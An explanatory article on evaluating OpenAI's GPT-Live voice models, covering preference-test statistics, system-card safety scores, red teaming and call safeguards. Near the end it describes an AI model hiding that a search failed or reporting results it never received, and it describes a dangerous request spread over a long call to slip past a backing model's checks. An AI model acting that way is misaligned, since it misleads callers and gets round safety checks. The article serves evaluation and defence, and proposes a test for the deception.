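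*τ-Elicitation* (2026) offers a good statistical method for comparing systems on tasks. It gives each system the same 200 tasks and compares the results task by task. If two systems were equally good, it wouldn't matter which result came from which, so the researchers randomly swap the results within pairs 100,000 times and check how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents also recommends repeated runs, and suggests human reviewers for naturalness and accent, which automatic scores can miss.

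### How many people a test needs

Suppose each participant chooses one of the two versions, with no ties. If people have no preference, about half will choose each. A test at 5% two-sided significance will wrongly report a preference, in either direction, about one time in twenty. With 80% power, it will detect a real preference of the expected size four times out of five. The number of judgments it needs is approximately:

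n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Here p is the true share of people who prefer the new version. For the July result, p is 0.757, so the fraction is about 1.34 divided by 0.257. Squaring it gives about 27.2, so the test needs 28 judgments.

| Real preference for the new version | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 75.7% (GPT-Live-1 over Advanced) | 28 |
| 69.2% (GPT-Live-1 mini over Advanced) | 51 |
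| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |

Nobody has published how often people prefer GPT-Live-1.1 to GPT-Live-1, but 55% would be respectable for an update that mostly changes accents and a few phrases. The sample size needed to detect a preference grows quickly as the preference nears 50%, because halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples it.

A small test would probably miss a slight preference for 1.1. With 28 judgments, at least 20 would have to favor 1.1 for the result to be statistically significant. If the true preference were 55%, that would happen only about 6% of the time. The rest of the time, the tester might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had changed nothing.

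Small differences unrelated to conversation also matter more when the models are this similar. A slightly nicer voice or a better backing model could easily explain a 55% preference, though it could hardly have explained July's 75.7% by itself. The one advantage of comparing such similar models is that participants are less likely to guess which is which.

The voice charges for 780 pairs of five-minute conversations would be only $390, but the conversations would take 130 hours. Recruitment would be easier if 78 people each judged ten pairs, but one person's judgments tend to be similar, so ten of them provide less information than one judgment from each of ten people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same person, the test would need nearly 1,500 judgments instead of 780.

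Accent takes much less time to test because listeners don't need to have a conversation. If they take 30 seconds to hear and compare two short recordings, 780 judgments take six and a half hours in total. Testing interruptions and progress phrases requires live conversations, but software can count them, so the test doesn't depend on a vote after each call.

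## Checking the safety of a voice model

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-Live-1.1, as it had for the July models, and lists it on its *Deployment safety* page. The Russian technology site 3DNews reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the new models follow safety rules less well than their predecessors in some cases. Anyone planning to use 1.1 with children or people in distress has reason to look up those cases in the card.

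A lower safety score can result from a worse model, a harder test or chance. The July card shows how OpenAI produces these scores and includes two regressions, in which a new model scored worse than the one it replaced. The card's figures apply only to GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini.

### Two sets of difficult prompts

OpenAI built one set of tests from real conversations that people had agreed to share, and took steps to remove personal details. It focused on cases in which Advanced had not given ideal answers. It then generated GPT-Live's responses in those cases and assessed whether the responses were safe.

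For the other set, OpenAI generated prompts from its written safety policies and converted them into speech. This lets OpenAI test situations that rarely appear in recordings. For instance, a policy on personal data might lead to a prompt asking Live to work out where a podcast host lives.

The real prompts are messier than the synthetic ones, and often include ambiguous remarks, long histories and people who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. The danger is clearer in the synthetic prompts, so a model can do well on them and still miss the same danger in an ordinary conversation.

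OpenAI transcribed the real recordings before generating the responses, but it doesn't specify whether the model then received the audio or only the text. If the model received only the text, the test would miss distress that shows only in the voice.

The card doesn't define the scores, but they are presumably the share of responses that OpenAI judged safe. Each cell below lists the score for the model behind Advanced, followed by the score for its GPT-Live successor.

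| Category | Real prompts, full model | Real prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, full model | Synthetic prompts, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
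| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |

All 16 synthetic scores rose, some by a lot. On the real prompts, six scores rose, four stayed the same and two fell. The biggest improvement on the real prompts was in illicit behaviour, where the full model's failure rate dropped from 26% to 3%.

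OpenAI also used red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They tested GPT-Live without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, to show what the model does when an outer filter misses something. They ran the first round before any safety training to get a baseline, and two more as OpenAI improved the safeguards. Their tests included scams, distorted audio, attempts to identify a speaker and voices that sounded like a child's.

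The early rounds led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice cloning and impersonation needed less work because the model already complied with policy in those areas. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust, but the card omits the number of testers, the success rate of attacks and the languages used. A company with customers in India therefore can't tell from the card whether anyone attacked the model in Hindi.

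The scores in the table include delegation, so a different backing model could change them even if the voice model stayed the same.

### Why the scores don't show how often harm occurs

OpenAI chose difficult prompts to test emotional reliance and did not weight them by how often people say such things, so GPT-Live-1's score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18% of emotional conversations go wrong.

If the model fails in 18% of situations like these, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a situation, about two conversations in 10,000 go wrong. If one in 100 does, 18 in 10,000 go wrong. The test score is the same in both cases, and the card doesn't include how often these situations occur. The synthetic set is even less useful for estimating that frequency, because OpenAI decided how many prompts of each kind to generate.

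In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI distinguished such "offline" tests from "online" measurements of live use, which can show how common a risk is and whether users' behaviour is changing. The offline tests are closer to a worst case and typically use very long conversations in which earlier models have already said something undesirable. OpenAI said in July that its monitoring can measure prevalence for GPT-Live too, but the card contains no such measurement.

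Difficult prompts are still useful, because random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If a developer checks 300 randomly chosen calls and finds no unsafe reply, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean calls. Testing a few hundred difficult prompts can show much sooner that a new version has become worse at something.

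### What a drop from 0.88 to 0.82 means

OpenAI reports that neither July regression was statistically significant. The larger one was in emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 against Advanced's 0.88. The other was in sexual content, where GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.95 against 0.97.

Whether the larger drop could easily be chance depends on how many prompts OpenAI used, which the card doesn't state. If each score is a share of n independent prompts, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far it tends to move by chance) is:

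standard error = √[(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n]

The sample sizes in this table are assumptions:

| Prompts per model (assumed) | Standard error | Size of the drop | Plausible range for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.2 standard errors | From a 16-point drop to a 4-point rise |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 2.4 standard errors | From an 11-point drop to a 1-point drop |

The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 1.96 standard errors. A drop this large would reach it with about 270 prompts, so OpenAI probably used fewer than that, if it ran an ordinary test of this kind. The drop in sexual content would be only 1.4 standard errors even with 400 prompts.

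The lack of a statistically significant difference therefore doesn't mean that GPT-Live-1 is as good as Advanced at avoiding emotional reliance. With 100 prompts, the result would be compatible with anything from slightly fewer failures than Advanced to more than twice as many.

If both models answered the same prompts, a better test would compare their results prompt by prompt. Suppose there were 100 prompts, and GPT-Live-1 failed the same 12 as Advanced plus six more. If the models were equally good, a six-to-none split in either direction would happen only about 3% of the time. But if they had only two failures in common, GPT-Live-1 would have failed 16 prompts that Advanced passed, and passed ten that Advanced failed. Equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing these counts.

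Another reason to take the drop seriously is that choosing prompts the old model handled badly tends to favour the new one. Suppose two equally good models each fail at random on 10% of prompts. On the prompts that the first one failed, the second would still pass 90%, and look much better. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, since Advanced scored 0.88, but any such bias should have helped GPT-Live-1.

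The same questions apply to the weaknesses that 3DNews reports in version 1.1. A two-point drop on a small set of hard prompts may not be meaningful, but a ten-point drop in the self-harm score on several hundred prompts would be a good reason to delay a launch. It also matters whether the predecessor in the comparison is GPT-Live-1 or Advanced.

### What happens when a conversation turns unsafe

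Suppose a caller asks GPT-Live to write a script for phoning pensioners and posing as their bank. The first safeguard is the model's own training, which should lead it to refuse and perhaps offer to explain how such scams work so that the caller can warn a relative. If GPT-Live delegates the request to a backing model, that model's safety training should also shape the result. But the voice model can leave out a warning when it rephrases the result.

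As the next safeguard, OpenAI checks both what the user says and what the model generates during the call. If the model starts dictating the script, these checks may catch it within a sentence or two.

Speech is harder to check than text because an app can't take back words the user has already heard, whereas it can hold back a written reply. At 150 words a minute, the user hears five words before a two-second check finishes. Five words of a scam script are of little use, but five words are enough to wrongly tell someone that two medicines are safe together ("Yes, that is completely fine"). OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly the checks act, how much they miss or how often they interrupt harmless conversations.

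When the system detects a problem, it can steer the model towards a safer answer, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's self-harm support for voice conversations, including crisis helplines that experts had vetted. Many people use voice because they aren't looking at the screen, so they won't see resources shown as text.

In higher-risk cases, the system can end the voice conversation. That makes sense for a would-be scammer, but it may also cut off a bank employee preparing a fraud-awareness course. A sudden hang-up could itself harm a person in crisis, so what they hear before the call ends matters a great deal.

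The last safeguard is monitoring and review after the call, for which OpenAI uses the same systems as it does for text. OpenAI can also act against users who break its rules. Reviewing calls can reveal a pattern, such as someone asking for one harmless-looking piece of the script in each of ten calls, but it happens too late to protect a person who has already heard something dangerous.

OpenAI described these safeguards for the July launch in ChatGPT, two months before GPT-Live reached the API. Developers should check which also apply to the API before relying on them. A telephone caller can't see support resources on a screen, for example, so a clinic's agent needs another way to respond to a caller in distress, such as transferring the call to a nurse.

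### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers. Parents can turn off ChatGPT Voice for their teenager through Parental Controls, and OpenAI may notify linked parents in higher-risk situations that involve signs of self-harm or suicidal intent.

These controls depend on the account. A 14-year-old who talks to Live on a parent's phone may get the adult version, and a parent who hasn't linked an account won't receive a notification. Even parents who have linked one may not be notified, since the wording is only "may notify", so getting no notification doesn't mean that nothing is wrong.

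The July card has no separate scores for younger users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for two of its text models, has a section that reports tests of safe answers for users under 18. A similar section for voice would be valuable, because teenagers may tell a friendly voice things they wouldn't type.

### Impersonation and watermarks

ChatGPT limits Live to preset voices, including the 13 new ones, and OpenAI says it has safeguards to stop GPT-Live from imitating a real person's voice. If a user asks Live to sound like a particular politician or the user's late father, it shouldn't comply.

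A rule against imitating individuals protects people's voices but doesn't prevent all deception. A scammer could still use a preset voice to pose as the tax office, and the call would be more convincing in Hindi or German with a local accent, so the model has to refuse to take part in the fraud. In the API, where OpenAI offers custom voices, protection also depends on who gets access and whose voice they use.

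On 31 July, OpenAI announced that supported GPT-Live audio in ChatGPT Voice and the API carries a SynthID watermark. SynthID, a Google DeepMind technology, adds a signal that people can't hear but software can detect. Anyone with a supported audio file can check it with OpenAI's public verification tool, and organisations can build the check into their own software.

A newsroom could use this tool to check a suspicious recording, but a pensioner on a phone call would have to record the call and upload the file first. Telephone lines also compress sound heavily, and OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rates for recorded phone calls.

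A watermark indicates that the audio came from OpenAI's systems, but it doesn't show whether the words are true. A doctor's honest advice may carry the watermark if the doctor uses GPT-Live to translate it for a patient. A scam call made with another company's voice model may carry no OpenAI signal, so the lack of a watermark doesn't show that the speaker is human.

The announcement came before version 1.1 and its new voices. To check whether the tool covers them, a tester can submit a supported recording of each voice, then repeat the check with a copy recorded over the phone.

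### Could a more natural voice increase emotional reliance?

OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that displaces relationships, obligations or other support. A user who stops having difficult conversations with people because Live is easier to talk to may have this problem, while one who practises those conversations with Live beforehand probably doesn't.

Emotional reliance was the weakest category for both July models on real prompts. Scores on synthetic prompts were much better, with GPT-Live-1 rising from 0.72 to 0.91 while it fell on the real ones. OpenAI's general explanation for such differences is that real conversations are more ambiguous and have longer histories. That fits emotional reliance especially well, because whether "You're the only one who gets me" is a joke or a bad sign can depend on how often the user has talked to the model before.

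For its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had already consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT's written responses should treat people in distress, and it reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what it wanted. But GPT-Live can also sound warm, laugh and murmur "mhmm" while the user is speaking, so its words are only part of what the user experiences.

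The best-known experiment on the subject, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and emotional dependence, but its advantage shrank among people who used it heavily, especially with the neutral voice.

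That is evidence against the idea that a more expressive voice always creates more dependence. But across all three groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The experiment also predates GPT-Live and its backchannels.

The more natural accents that OpenAI promised in October could lead people to use Live more. A Hindi speaker who found the July model stiff and foreign may now talk to Live for an hour instead of five minutes. Much of that hour may go to harmless uses such as recipes and homework, but some people will find it easier to confide in a voice that sounds like someone from home. The grandmotherly voice, Bubbie, could appeal to people who miss their own grandmother.

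It seems plausible that better voices will increase reliance for a minority of users, mainly by making long conversations more pleasant. There is no direct evidence that GPT-Live-1.1 has done this. OpenAI said in July that it was starting to measure emotional reliance over longer periods, which is the right kind of study because attachment develops over weeks.

A good study would randomly assign people to a local-sounding voice or an older one, using the same model for both, and follow them for at least a month. It should measure how long they talk to Live, what they talk about and how much time they spend with other people. Comparing people who chose Bubbie with people who chose Cove would be much less informative, since the two groups may have differed before they chose a voice.

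Time spent talking is a poor measure of success for a companion or coaching app. If a developer tests a warmer voice and calls become 30% longer, the app might have become more useful, or it might have become harder to leave. Asking users what they did after the call would help distinguish the two.

### The Preparedness Framework and delegation

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in a category needs stronger safeguards before release.

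OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group decided in July that neither GPT-Live-1 nor GPT-Live-1 mini could plausibly be High in any category "when operating without delegation". For cybersecurity, OpenAI cites the voice models' limited tools. It didn't run self-improvement tests because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Skipping those tests is reasonable if GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below High in self-improvement, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it was.

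In ChatGPT Voice, GPT-Live routinely delegates work to a much more capable model, so users can reach that model by talking. If someone asks a dangerous question about a pathogen, GPT-Live's limited knowledge offers little protection because it can pass the question on. OpenAI says the backing model's safeguards apply to delegated work. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI has also added automated monitors that can interrupt or end the call, and it can degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it.

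This arrangement is sensible when OpenAI runs both models. However, 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reports that developers using the API can choose the backing model for GPT-Live-1.1. If a developer connects an open model with few restrictions, few restrictions apply to the delegated work. OpenAI may still check the conversation, but the developer has taken over part of the safety checking.

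Even a well-protected backing model can lack context. If a caller spreads a dangerous request over 20 minutes and the app sends only the part of the transcript since the last handoff, each question may look harmless by itself. Developers who run their own backing model can reduce this risk by sending it more of the conversation or by having another model review the whole transcript.

OpenAI promised in July to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. Live has since gained plugins and access to Work. The July reasoning still applies if only the backing model operates these, but not if the voice model can use any of them directly. Either way, a July decision about GPT-Live-1 doesn't resolve the question of safeguards for version 1.1.

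Delegation also gives a voice assistant new ways to mislead its user. The backing model may hide that a search failed, or the voice model may report a result it never received. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which probably do much of Live's delegated work, has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. One of its tests is called "Broken Search Tool".

The July card for GPT-Live has no test of whether callers are told when a search fails, but a developer can run one on version 1.1 by disconnecting the search tool, asking 50 questions that need it, and counting how often the caller hears that the search failed. A correct answer should still count as a failure if it comes with a claim to have looked it up.
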